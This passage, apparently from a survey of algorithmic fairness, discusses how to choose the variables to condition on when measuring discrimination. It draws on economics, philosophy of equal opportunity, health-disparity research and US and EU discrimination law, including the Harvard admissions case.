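where sd(A) is the standard deviation of A and ε is a threshold that the regulator sets. In words, the disallowed inputs must reveal almost nothing about sex or race that the allowed ones do not already reveal. The regulator has to test inputs together because a harmless one can become informative in combination. If men and women are equally likely to own pets, but only among men do pet owners earn more, then pet ownership and salary together say more about a person's sex than salary alone. The final definition also lets the regulator pool values,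 for instance by treating ages 30 to 40 as one group.

The second check is that the decision never changes when an applicant's sensitive attributes change but the allowed inputs stay the same. This must hold for every possible applicant, whereas most of the criteria above concern probabilities.

Chockler and Halpern show that allowing another variable can make a system fail this check when it would otherwise pass. Suppose that in a bank's data all women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and all men have high salaries and high impulsivity. The bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, which is everyone, so the decision does not depend on sex. If the regulator now allows salary, the check changes a woman's sex but keeps her low salary. Her impulsivity becomes high and the bank rejects her, so the system fails even though it still approves every real applicant.

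Once the regulator allows a variable, the bank can use any information it contains. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that encodes gender in salaries by changing the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, and they rely on an alert regulator to notice. In a risk-adjusted regression, that digit would matter only to the extent that it predicted repayment.

Their hardest example is a state government that prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because their graduates have done best in the past. The preference excludes a disproportionate number of African-American applicants. University rank is relevant to the purpose here, unlike the diploma at Duke Power, but they still think the government would need a strong case for using it.

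### Equally qualified since when?

A variable can be relevant to a decision because someone else discriminated earlier. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) argue in *Systemic Discrimination* that economists usually measure only the direct effect of group identity on a decision, and so miss discrimination that affects it through other decisions. Their framework separates the direct effect from this indirect discrimination.

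Let S be the *signal*, everything an employer sees about an applicant apart from their group, and let d(g, s) be the decision for a member of group g with signal s. Let y be the *reference qualification*, which is whatever the researcher holds fixed in order to call two people equally qualified. For groups w and b, Bohren and colleagues define:

- *Direct discrimination* occurs at signal s if d(w, s) ≠ d(b, s).
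- *Total discrimination* at qualification y is E[d(w, S) | w, y] − E[d(b, S) | b, y], the difference in average treatment between equally qualified members of the two groups.
- *Systemic discrimination* at qualification y is E[d(w, S) | w, y] − E[d(w, S) | b, y], the difference that would remain if the employer applied its rule for group w to both groups. One can also apply the rule for group b to both.

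Bohren and colleagues point out that there was no direct discrimination at Duke Power, because the company treated black and white employees with the same education alike. In the invented figures above, total discrimination is 20 points, all of it systemic, if y is the ability to do the job, and zero if y is the diploma.

In an example from Bohren and colleagues, three economists study the same doctors' recommendations for cancer screening. The first gives the doctors identical medical files for black and white patients and finds that they recommend screening slightly less often for white patients. The second has nurses write the files after hearing identical histories and finds that doctors recommend screening more often for white patients, because the nurses describe those patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a much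 larger gap in favour of white patients, because black patients are less likely to know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer. A rule based on the purpose of screening would favour the third comparison, but Bohren and colleagues regard all three as legitimate studies of different parts of the system.

Bohren and colleagues measured systemic discrimination in two experiments. In the first, they sent fictitious applications to car-industry employers. Among applicants with no experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively black names. Among applicants with experience, the gap was only 4 points. But experience raised callbacks by 10 points, and black applicants would have had less of it because of the gap among inexperienced applicants. After estimating how many jobs people could apply for and how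 often a callback led to a job, they attributed about half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring to the first round, a half that a study holding experience fixed would have missed.

In the second experiment, a language model wrote recommendation letters for identical résumés with male or female names. Hiring managers assigned 21% higher wages to men with letters written for men than to women with letters written for women. When the women had the men's letters, the difference was no longer significant. A manager who considered only the letters would have been using evidence that seemed relevant.

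Comparing a woman with a man of equal ability will reveal the discrimination if a letter merely describes her less favourably, but not if earlier discrimination changed her ability. Bohren and colleagues call the first kind of systemic discrimination *informational*, since it distorts only the signal, and the second *technological*. Someone whom employers repeatedly turned away may have learned less on the job and may now be less productive. A comparison at equal current productivity treats the resulting gap as justified, because the hiring decision is about productivity. To count the gap as discrimination, a researcher has to choose an earlier reference point, such as productivity on first entering the labour market, and the purpose of the present decision gives no reason to choose it.

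## Choosing variables by responsibility, need or public judgement

Political philosophers have proposed that nobody should lose out because of things they are not responsible for, which gives a reason to start the comparison earlier in people's lives.

### Circumstances and effort

The economist John Roemer gave this idea a mathematical form. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer, 2002) traces a person's success to circumstances, effort and policy. *Circumstances* are things that a person cannot control, or that society does not wish to hold the person responsible for. *Effort* covers the actions that society does hold people responsible for, and *policy* is whatever a planner can change. People with the same circumstances belong to the same *type*. Opportunities are equal when results depend, as far as possible, only on effort.

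In terms of conditional parity, type is the protected attribute and effort is the permitted variable. In one of Roemer's examples, the result is earning capacity, parents' social class defines the type, and years of schooling measure effort. The state would divide its education budget so that people with similar amounts of schooling earned about the same on average, whatever their parents' class. This would mean spending more per pupil in poor neighbourhoods.

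Roemer then notes that, in his example, rich and poor children complete different amounts of schooling even if schools spend the same on them. The distribution of effort within a type is therefore itself a circumstance, and comparing people by years of schooling would hold poor children responsible for that circumstance. He instead measures effort by a person's rank within their own type.

In Roemer's example, effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. The table shows who is comparable with whom.

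| Advantaged person | Effort | Disadvantaged person with the same effort | Effort of disadvantaged person with the same rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of type | 1.00 | Ahead of 75% of their type | 0.25 |
| Ahead of 25% | 1.25 | Top of their type | 0.50 |
| Middle | 1.50 | Nobody | 0.75 |
| Top of type | 2.00 | Nobody | 1.25 |

If people are matched on equal effort, three quarters of each type have no counterpart in the other, but everyone has one if they are matched on effort rank within their own type. Roemer uses this rank to measure how hard someone tried, so a disadvantaged person with an effort of 1.25 counts as having tried very hard, while an advantaged person with the same effort does not.

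Effort measured by rank within a type can justify differences within that type, but never a difference between the types' overall rates. Each type has the same share of people at every rank, so rank is independent of type. Conditional parity given rank therefore implies demographic parity, and the explained gap of Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders is always zero. In *How to Equalize Opportunities*, Roemer (2009) presents the goal as equality across types, with inequality remaining inside each type.

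Exact equality at every rank is usually out of reach, so in practice Roemer recommends the policy φ that maximizes

∫₀¹ min over t of v(t, π, φ) dπ

where v(t, π, φ) is the result for a person of type t at rank π. At each rank, the planner looks only at the type that does worst, then averages over ranks. Unlike a parity criterion, this gives the planner no reason to make the advantaged type worse off unless doing so helps someone else.

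### Where circumstances end

The formula needs a list of circumstances, and Roemer, *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, leaves it to the researcher to identify the important ones. The choice affects everyone's rank. A woman with five years of higher education might rank near the top among all women but near the bottom among women whose parents are both doctors.

Roemer also attributes to effort everything that the list leaves out. If the list contains only parents' class, the effects of talent, sex, race and luck all count as effort. He calls this a politically conservative assumption because it makes policies less generous to disadvantaged types than they should be. The assumption resembles the benevolent viewpoint that Kilbertus and colleagues describe, in which an influence is acceptable until somebody objects to it.

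Even a long list would not settle what people are responsible for. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed in 1981 that people are responsible for their preferences but not for their resources. Roemer replies that resources such as family background shape preferences. Ranking people within types corrects for this influence only where the whole type shares it. If a child's parents discouraged study more than other parents of the same class, the child will still rank low, and this will look like a lack of effort.

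David Jenkins also objects to the comparison between types, arguing that Roemer's model wrongly assumes we can compare the efforts of people in radically unequal circumstances. Treating equal rank within types as equal effort is a convention. The top tenth of one type may have tried harder than the top tenth of another, and we could not tell from data on ranks.

### Alice, Anna, Bob and Ben

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, apply these ideas to predictive algorithms. They divide a person's features into those we may hold the person accountable for and those we may not. They call a comparison at equal absolute effort *Rawlsian*, after the philosopher John Rawls, and a comparison at equal rank *luck egalitarian*.

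Their example has four job applicants, with sex as the circumstance and years of education as effort. The last two columns add two possible hiring rules.

| Applicant | Years | Rank within own sex | Hire anyone with at least 5 years | Hire the top of each sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1 | Hired | Hired |
| Anna | 3 | 2 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Bob | 5 | 2 | Hired | Rejected |
| Ben | 7 | 1 | Hired | Hired |

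The five-year rule treats Alice and Bob alike, so it satisfies conditional parity given years. It fails conditional parity given rank, because Bob gets a job and Anna, who has the same rank, does not. Hiring the top of each sex instead satisfies conditional parity given rank but fails it given years.

Bob could fairly complain that he is as well educated as Alice. Roemer's examples concern a state distributing school budgets or medical care, where the policy is meant to compensate for circumstances. An employer with two posts to fill has a different aim, and rank within one's sex may be a poor guide to who can do the work. Heidari and colleagues distinguish *formal* equality of opportunity, which requires employers to judge applicants only on relevant qualifications, from *substantive* equality, which also requires fair access to those qualifications. The rule that only the purpose of the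 decision matters is close to formal equality. Roemer's theory is substantive, and it doesn't specify how much of the burden of earlier unfairness a particular employer should bear.

Heidari and colleagues also use the theory to identify the assumptions behind familiar metrics. They compare what people receive with what they should receive based only on the features they are accountable for. Using equalized odds then amounts to assuming that everyone with the same true outcome deserves the same, while using demographic parity amounts to assuming that everyone deserves the same regardless of outcome.

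Predictive parity rests on the assumption that people deserve treatment that matches their predicted risk. Heidari and colleagues give drunk driving as a case where this is plausible. The law punishes equally dangerous drunk drivers alike, whether or not they crash, because the difference between them is luck.

They derive predictive parity from the luck-egalitarian definition by treating the two possible predictions as two ranks. This works only if the same share of each group gets each prediction. If an algorithm predicts that 30% of one group and 60% of another will pass an exam, a predicted pass puts a student in the top 30% of the first group but only in the top 60% of the second, and those are not equal ranks in Roemer's sense.

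Heidari and colleagues take the division between the two kinds of feature as given. They leave it to experts and the people affected, and mention Roemer's proposal that societies decide it democratically.

### Justifiers and claims

Responsibility is not the only thing that might entitle one person to more than another. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, use a *justifier*, J, for whatever justifies unequal results, which could be need, responsibility or contribution. With U for the benefit a person receives and G for membership in a socially salient group, their principle requires

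E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

for every pair of groups and every j. This is conditional parity for average benefits, with the justifier as the permitted variable. They present it as a necessary condition for fairness, which a procedure could meet and still be unfair for some other reason.

A procedure can make mistakes and still satisfy the principle if the mistakes do not affect one group more than another. Every court convicts some innocent people, which is unjust to each of them. If it convicts 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men, Loi and colleagues hold that the procedure is also unfair. They would not call it unfair if the difference were between people born on odd and even dates, because birth dates do not shape social life.

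An example about exams, which they adapt from an article by Long, shows how much depends on J. An imperfect grader gives each of 606 papers an A or a B, and each paper objectively deserves one of those grades.

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 102 | 201 |
| Of these, graded A | 2 (2%) | 200 (99.5%) |
| Papers that deserve a B | 201 | 102 |
| Of these, graded A | 1 (0.5%) | 100 (98%) |
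| Papers graded A | 3 | 300 |
| Of these, deserve an A | 2 (67%) | 200 (67%) |
| Papers graded B | 300 | 3 |
| Of these, deserve a B | 200 (67%) | 2 (67%) |

An A is equally reliable for Muslim and Buddhist students, and so is a B, so the grades satisfy predictive parity. But a Muslim student with a B paper is far more likely to get an A than a Buddhist student with an A paper. If the quality of the paper is what justifies a grade, the grading is grossly unfair. Defending it by predictive parity requires holding that the grade itself is the justifier, which is hard to believe about an exam.

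Loi and colleagues also separate explaining a gap from justifying it. Suppose a grader makes more mistakes with young students, and one religious group is younger. Age could explain the whole difference in error rates between the religious groups. The philosopher Beigang argues in a similar case that the procedure is biased only against the young. Loi and colleagues reply that it is also unfair to the religious group if the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of the society. Age doesn't make anyone deserve a worse grade, so it doesn't belong in J, however well it predicts the errors.

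The principle does not specify J, which has to come from a separate theory of justice. Any such theory will work, so the principle is useful for checking whether a metric fits a moral view. But two people who disagree about whether grades should reward effort or quality will reach different verdicts even if both apply the principle correctly.

Equal averages also do not guarantee equal chances for individuals. Suppose every deserving student in one group has a 50% chance of an A, while in the other group half of the deserving students are certain to get one and half are certain not to. The groups' average chances are equal. The philosopher Sune Holm defended group metrics with John Broome's principle that people with equally strong claims to a good should have equal chances of getting it. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi object that Broome's principle concerns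 each individual's chances, which group metrics do not equalize.

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) works in the opposite direction, from existing metrics to the moral views behind them. Its *claim differentiator* plays the same role as the justifier, since people with the same value for it have equal claims to the benefit.

| Metric | Who has equal claims |
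|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone |
| Conditional parity | People with the same value of the permitted variable |
| Equal opportunity | People with the good outcome; the metric ignores everyone else |
| Equalized odds | People with the same true outcome |
| Predictive parity | People who received the same decision |

Spelling out what a metric implies about people's claims can expose a weak defence of it. If a bank adopts equal opportunity for loans, it assumes that only people who would repay have a claim worth considering, and that a loan is worth the same to all of them. At Berkeley, conditioning on department would mean that applicants to English and to engineering could have different claims to a place, which neither merit nor need seems to justify. A better defence is that they applied for different places, so their claims did not compete, but that assumes they chose freely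 where to apply.

Even when people agree about claims, other choices remain open. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug that cures patients but gives some of them severe side effects. They score a cure without side effects as 0, a year of untreated disease as −0.4 and a cure with side effects as −0.8. On these scores, treatment is worthwhile for patients who have more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Fewer minority patients meet that threshold, because clinical trials did not represent them well.

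Demographic parity can lower a patient's expected score even when all patients have equal claims, the case in which it looks like the right metric. A hospital that was already treating everyone with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects would have to treat some minority patients with a lower chance. Treating a patient with a 30% chance would lower the expected score from −0.4 to −0.56. Baumann and colleagues suggest maximizing the expected benefit of the worse-off group instead. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) turns the link between moral views and metrics into a step-by-step procedure that starts with an ethical analysis of the particular case and ends with a metric to implement.

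### Need and the Institute of Medicine definition

Health researchers hold that medical treatment should follow need. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, built this principle into a widely used definition of disparity. *Disparities in defining disparities* (Duan, Meng and colleagues, 2008) gives the definition as a racial or ethnic difference in quality of care that remains after setting aside differences in clinical need, patients' preferences, the appropriateness of treatment and access to care.

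Duan and colleagues call a variable an *allowable covariate* if it is a justifiable cause of a difference and researchers should therefore adjust for it. Differences due to any other variable count as part of the disparity. In their main illustration, need and preference are allowable, but education and insurance coverage are not. Researchers commonly count differences due to income as part of the disparity too, since being poor is no reason for a doctor to offer less treatment.

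Access to care is a harder case. Duan and colleagues think it should be allowable in a study of what happens to patients in the clinic, because the clinician did not decide who got there. They would not allow it in a study of a whole health system, because the system is responsible for people it fails to reach. The choice therefore depends on whose conduct the study examines as well as on what patients deserve.

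Adjusting for patients' preferences raises the difficulty that Roemer found in Dworkin's theory. If patients decline treatment because doctors mistreated them in the past, the adjustment removes the effects of that mistreatment from the disparity.

### When income affects need

Adjusting for need is difficult because need is usually related to variables that researchers do not allow in the adjustment, such as income. Poverty and illness make each other more likely. If a researcher gives one group the other's level of illness but leaves its incomes unchanged, the resulting population may be impossible.

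Duan and colleagues offer two methods, which depend on the direction of cause. Let N stand for the non-allowable variables, and let group 1 be the reference group:

- If need affects N, give group 2 the overall distribution of need found in group 1, and let N change along with it. Each member of group 2 gets the weight P₁(need) / P₂(need).
- If N affects need, equalize need separately at each value of N. The weight is P₁(need | N) / P₂(need | N).

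American survey data on whether people had used mental health services in the past year illustrate the difference. About 14.4% of white respondents had used them, compared with 6.8% of Afro-Caribbean respondents, a gap of 7.64 percentage points. It is allowable to condition on need but not on immigrant status.

| Share with a clinical need | White | Afro-Caribbean |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the United States | 41.6% | 55.8% |
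| Immigrants | 30.9% | 33.9% |
| All | 41.3% | 41.2% |

Overall need is almost identical, so the first method barely changes the gap, which becomes 7.62 points. But Afro-Caribbean respondents had greater need than white respondents both among immigrants and among people born in the country. This difference doesn't appear in the overall figures because immigrants had less need, and two thirds of Afro-Caribbean respondents were immigrants, compared with about 3% of white respondents. The second method gives a gap of 8.84 points. Duan and colleagues prefer it because a need for mental health care cannot cause someone to be born abroad.

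The second method can mislead when the non-allowable variable is income. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of poor people and 20% of rich people need a treatment. A quarter of group 1 and three quarters of group 2 are poor, so 30% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 need treatment. Doctors treat 50% of those in need in group 1, 30% of those in need in group 2, and nobody else. Each group then has a treatment rate of 15%.

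The two groups already have equal need at each income level, so the second method does not adjust the figures and finds no disparity. Yet a sick person in group 2 is much less likely to get treatment than one in group 1. Poverty causes extra illness in group 2, and the extra treatment for it exactly offsets the doctors' neglect. The first method would find a gap of 6 points (9% against 15%), even though its causal assumption is wrong here.

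The two methods differ in how they classify the path from income through need to treatment. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' rule, the path is acceptable because it passes through a permitted variable. Duan and colleagues' second method counts it as part of the disparity because it starts from a variable they do not allow. They acknowledge that this is debatable, and that leaving the path out of the disparity would treat income as both allowable and non-allowable. They also think that causation usually runs in both directions, but leave that case to later work.

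### Value judgements inside the estimate

In *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, Jackson (2019) separates two reasons to adjust for a variable. Researchers may consider it a fair source of difference, or they may need to remove confounding when estimating what an intervention would do. His methods use variables of the first kind, called allowable covariates, to define the disparity, and use other covariates only to deal with confounding. An ordinary regression doesn't make this distinction, so a researcher who adds income to reduce confounding also removes income-related differences from the measured disparity.

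In *The Importance of Equity Value Judgments and Estimator-Estimand Alignment in Measuring Disparity*, Chang, Nguyen and Jackson (2023) used simulations to examine this problem. They compared seven estimators, which imply different judgements about what is allowable. A researcher can therefore make a moral choice by picking a statistical method, perhaps without noticing.

The same variable can also be allowable for one question but not for another. Jackson, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions*, studied a trial of ways to help people control high blood pressure. They adjusted for age because black participants were often younger and younger people control their blood pressure more easily, so the age difference could hide the barriers that black participants faced. They did not adjust for socioeconomic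 status because it was a main cause of those barriers.

However, blood pressure becomes allowable when the question is whether doctors increase patients' medication fairly, since it is the reason for the medication. In a hypothetical example from Jackson and colleagues, doctors increase medication 8 percentage points more often for black patients, but only because uncontrolled blood pressure is 40 percentage points more common among them. There is no gap between patients with equal blood pressure control.

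Researchers can make such judgements visible by publishing more than one result. Ross, Inose and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity*, did this for 1,748 patients in three trials of methadone and buprenorphine, two drugs that treat opioid addiction and generally work better at higher doses. They first adjusted only for age and sex, so the disparity still reflected differences in drug history, other illnesses and withdrawal symptoms. They then adjusted for those differences too, because clinicians may reasonably consider them when choosing a dose. The table compares black patients with white patients and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

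| | Adjusted for age and sex | Adjusted for everything recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Buprenorphine dose, week 4 | −2.5 mg (−4.6 to −0.5) | −2.3 mg (−6.2 to 1.6) |
| Methadone dose, week 4 | −16.7 mg (−30.7 to −2.7) | −13.8 mg (−25.3 to −2.4) |
| Share on a higher dose of either drug, week 3 | −19.9 points (−34.4 to −5.4) | −11.5 points (−26.7 to 3.8) |

The average doses hardly depend on whether one thinks clinicians should consider withdrawal symptoms, so there is a gap to explain either way. The share of patients on a higher dose depends more on that judgement. The second set of estimates is imprecise because only 138 of the patients were black.

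Neither set includes the trial a patient joined. When Ross and colleagues also held the trial fixed, alongside age and sex, the buprenorphine gap fell to 1.6 mg, but it stayed at 2.5 mg when they left out one trial with only eight black patients. Whether to adjust for the trial depends partly on whether unequal access to particular trials counts as part of the disparity.

The choice of variables matters much more in other data. Qian, Li and Chen (2026), in *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, studied 3,429 older Americans with dementia. After adjusting for age, gender and health, they found that the odds of a timely diagnosis were 0.71 times as high for black patients as for white patients, and 0.61 times as high for Hispanic patients. When they also adjusted for income, education, neighbourhood and access to care, these ratios rose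 to 0.92 and 0.90, and neither differed significantly from 1.

A hospital could cite the second pair of figures as evidence that it treats everyone alike. Qian and colleagues, who follow the Institute of Medicine definition, report the first pair as the disparity and use the added variables to find its causes. Education accounted for 48% of the disparity for black patients and 62% for Hispanic patients. They count differences due to access to care as part of the disparity, although the version of the definition that Duan and colleagues quote would exclude them.

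### Asking the public

If philosophers and health researchers disagree, one could ask the people the decisions affect. In 2018, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed several hundred people about which facts a court may fairly use to predict reoffending. Respondents' answers depended on whether a fact was relevant and whether it described something the defendant had chosen, among other considerations. Respondents also disagreed about which facts had these properties.

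Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, let 30 people without expertise in AI make more of an auditor's decisions. They showed participants a model that used 20 features to rate credit applicants. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose the features on which the model should not discriminate, picked a fairness metric for each and set the largest gap they would tolerate.

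The analysis covers 26 of the participants, who between them chose 19 of the 20 features to be protected, all except the amount of credit requested. Each participant chose between one and eleven features, with an average of six. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, chosen by 21 participants each, followed by age with 20. But 15 chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, and 10 chose the purpose of the loan, which a bank might well consider a legitimate reason to refuse.

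The participants also disagreed about metrics. Of the 128 feature-metric pairs, 31 used counterfactual fairness, 28 used a metric the participant had designed, and 18 used conditional parity. Nobody chose demographic parity. Twenty participants used different metrics for different features. One participant who chose conditional parity for applicants with many dependents also wanted to take salary or savings into account. Tolerances were mostly strict, often below 5%, but for the custom metrics they ranged from 0.5% to 40%.

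Luo and colleagues left out the other four participants because those four thought a fair model was one that used the right inputs to judge whether people could afford a loan. Excluding them made the analysis more coherent, but it also narrowed the disagreement by removing the people closest to the view that only risk should count.

The sample is too small and unusual to represent public opinion. Luo and colleagues recruited through social media and university channels, 19 of the 30 participants were in their twenties, and nearly all had degrees. The participants disagreed a lot despite being so similar, which suggests that a larger survey would not find a consensus, although it could find a majority.

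A majority vote can produce a list of protected features even when people disagree. If these 26 participants had voted on each feature separately, they would have protected only gender, foreign-worker status, age and telephone. A bank could use that list to choose which groups to compare, but it would still have to decide whether to compare men and women with the same income, the same savings or the same credit history.

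## How discrimination law chooses the comparison

Courts have to choose a conditioning variable, because a judge has to decide whether a particular employer, university or insurer broke the law. American judges often make this choice indirectly, by deciding which side has to prove what.

### Business necessity

US law separates *disparate treatment*, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in AI*, explain that workers have to prove intent only for disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, covers both. A disparate-impact case has up to three steps:

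1. The workers show that a practice, such as a strength test, excludes a larger share of one group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The workers can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its purpose and exclude fewer of them.

The comparison in step 1 does not hold the test result fixed, since that would assume the test is legitimate. The test result becomes a permitted variable only if the employer shows in step 2 that the test is legitimate. This applies the skeptic viewpoint of Kilbertus and colleagues to one practice at a time.

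Step 3 makes the law stricter than a rule that permits any criterion that predicts good work. Suppose a strength test excludes half of the women who apply, and a second test predicts performance equally well but excludes only a fifth. An employer that insists on the first test can lose a discrimination case even though the test is relevant to the job. Whether a variable is legitimate therefore depends partly on what else the employer could have used.

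Federal guidelines from 1978 suggest a threshold for step 1. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) describes it as a presumption of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Berkeley's overall admission rate for women was just under 80% of the rate for men, but the guidelines cover employment rather than admissions, and American courts have resisted treating any such figure as decisive.

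### Tainted variables

Sex and race discrimination cases are among the most common uses of regression in court, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011). The two sides often disagree about whether to control for job rank. Lawyers call a control variable *tainted* if the employer's own discrimination may have affected it.

Suppose a firm has 100 men and 100 women who are equally able. It promotes 60 of the men and 30 of the women, then pays every senior employee $80,000 and every junior employee $60,000. Men earn $72,000 on average and women $66,000. A regression that leaves out rank shows this $6,000 gap, while one that controls for rank shows no gap. If the firm promoted men out of favouritism, controlling for rank hides the discrimination. But if fewer women were promoted because more of them had joined recently, and nobody is eligible for promotion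 in the first few years, a regression that left out both rank and length of service would make the firm appear to discriminate when it had not.

*Trout v. Hidalgo*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 1981, concerned women at a Navy computing centre. Women held about 24% of the positions at GS-12, a middle grade, and about 10% at the next grade up. The women's expert compared the salaries of men and women with the same education and experience but did not hold grade fixed. Grade largely determines a federal employee's salary, so holding it fixed would have removed most of the gap the women were complaining about.

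The Navy's side objected to counting the grade at which each woman had started. In its brief, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that women advanced at much the same pace as men with similar computer experience, if initial placements and anything before 1972 were excluded. The trial court, however, found discrimination in both initial placement and promotion. According to the brief, the appeals court later held that the women could not sue over initial placements or over decisions made before 1972. Bohren, Hull and Imas leave it to the researcher to decide how far back to start the comparison. Here the appeals court's ruling decided it, but on the basis of limits on who can sue over what. A placement in 1970 could still have been unfair even though it came too early for a lawsuit.

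Rank can also be part of the complaint. In *Craik v. Minnesota State University Board*, women who taught at St. Cloud University alleged discrimination in both rank and pay. Holding rank fixed in a pay regression would have meant assuming that the university had not discriminated in rank, which the women disputed.

### What a regression must include

An employer can nearly always name another factor that might explain a gap. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the employer was North Carolina's agricultural extension service, which advised farmers and households. Until 1965 it had separate white and black branches and paid its black employees less. After it merged the branches, some of the pay gap remained. The plaintiffs used regressions to compare employees with the same job title, education and length of service, and found that black employees earned $331 less than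 white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975.

The appeals court dismissed the regressions because other factors also affected pay. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Brennan wrote that a missing variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it. A regression should account for the major factors but need not include every measurable one. If it leaves out too much, it can still be inadmissible.

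Lower courts went further and required critics to support their objections with evidence. Under the Second Circuit's *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ.* (1988), a party that complains of a missing factor has to show that including it would weaken the evidence of a disparity. In an earlier case about black agents at the Drug Enforcement Administration, a court found that they were 16% less likely than white agents to start at the higher of two grades. The U.S. Department of Justice objected that this comparison ignored whether both groups were equally likely to have the specialized experience required for the higher grade. The trial court rejected the government's criticisms of the agents' regression because the government had never backed them with data. The government may have been right about experience, but an employer usually holds the personnel files, so it is reasonable to expect the employer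 to do the analysis.

*Bazemore* addresses variables that a regression omits and gives much less guidance on which included variables should be removed. The plaintiffs themselves controlled for job title, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners* (1985) framed the claim as a comparison with white employees "holding the same jobs". Controlling for job title made the pay claim hard to dismiss, but it also prevented the regressions from detecting bias in promotions, which the plaintiffs had to challenge separately.

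The employer had no duty under Title VII before 1972, when the statute first covered public employers, but the justices held that it broke the law if it kept paying black employees less after that date because of their race. An analyst who controlled for each person's 1971 salary would have removed the gap that the court considered unlawful.

### The personal rating at Harvard

Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to the use of race in admissions, sued Harvard in 2014, alleging in part that the university penalized Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions staff rated applicants on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities. The personal rating covered traits such as kindness and courage, which staff judged from essays, recommendation letters and interviews. On average, Asian American applicants had higher academic ratings than white applicants but lower personal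 ratings.

Each side hired an economist to analyse six years of applications. Peter Arcidiacono, for the plaintiffs, left the personal rating out of his preferred model as a tainted variable because he thought race had influenced it. The plaintiffs pointed out that alumni who had met the applicants gave Asian Americans and white applicants similar personal scores. David Card, for Harvard, kept the rating in because he thought leaving it out caused omitted-variable bias. He argued that it contained information from essays and letters that was not available elsewhere in the data, and that a group could be weaker on average in those respects just as it could be stronger academically.

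Arcidiacono and Card also disagreed about which applicants to compare. Arcidiacono excluded recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants on the dean's special list, because Harvard admitted them at far higher rates and by what looked like different standards. They made up about 5% of applicants but about 30% of those admitted. Card included them because the same committee chose the whole class. He also modelled each year separately, because applicants compete only with others in the same year. Arcidiacono combined the years to get more precise estimates.

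| Model | Personal rating | Effect of being Asian American rather than white |
|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono | Left out | About −1 percentage point |
| Arcidiacono | Held fixed | More than half of that penalty remains |
| Card | Left out | About −0.3 points, statistically significant |
| Card | Held fixed | Less than 0.1 points, not significant |

One point is a lot when only about 5% of ordinary applicants get in. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom later wrote in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate without the penalty. The table also shows that the personal rating explains only part of the disagreement. When both models omit the rating, Arcidiacono's estimate is still about three times Card's, because the models use different applicant pools and differ in some other controls.

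Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She preferred Card's pool of applicants but considered results both with and without the personal rating. She thought the gap in ratings might come partly from what teachers and counsellors had written, and she did not rule out some unconscious bias among admissions staff. But she found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard, holding that its consideration of race in admissions was unlawful, but did not settle the economists' dispute.

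No regression on these data could have shown whether Harvard's staff marked Asian Americans down. If they did, Asian Americans' ratings would be lower than their other achievements predict, but the same would be true if their essays and letters were weaker on average. To tell the two apart, someone would have had to give staff the same files with the applicants' race concealed or changed. Even that would not detect bias in a teacher's letter, for which Harvard might or might not be responsible.

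### Comparable situations in Europe

In European Union law, *direct discrimination* means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. *Indirect discrimination* means that a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court can therefore use a conditioning variable to decide who is comparable or to decide whether the disadvantage is justified. The difference matters because, as Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues note, direct discrimination is hard to justify.

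Whether insurers may price by sex can depend on whether men and women are considered comparable. Men and women differ in life expectancy and in how often they crash cars, so an insurer could argue that their situations are not comparable. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice started from the premise that they are comparable, which it found in the EU's directive on equal treatment, and struck down an exception that had let insurers price by sex. Under the rule that only the purpose of the decision matters, sex would have been relevant because it predicts cost. Boonen and colleagues add that many European insurers have since stopped collecting data on gender. These insurers can't easily check whether men and women with the same driving record pay the same.

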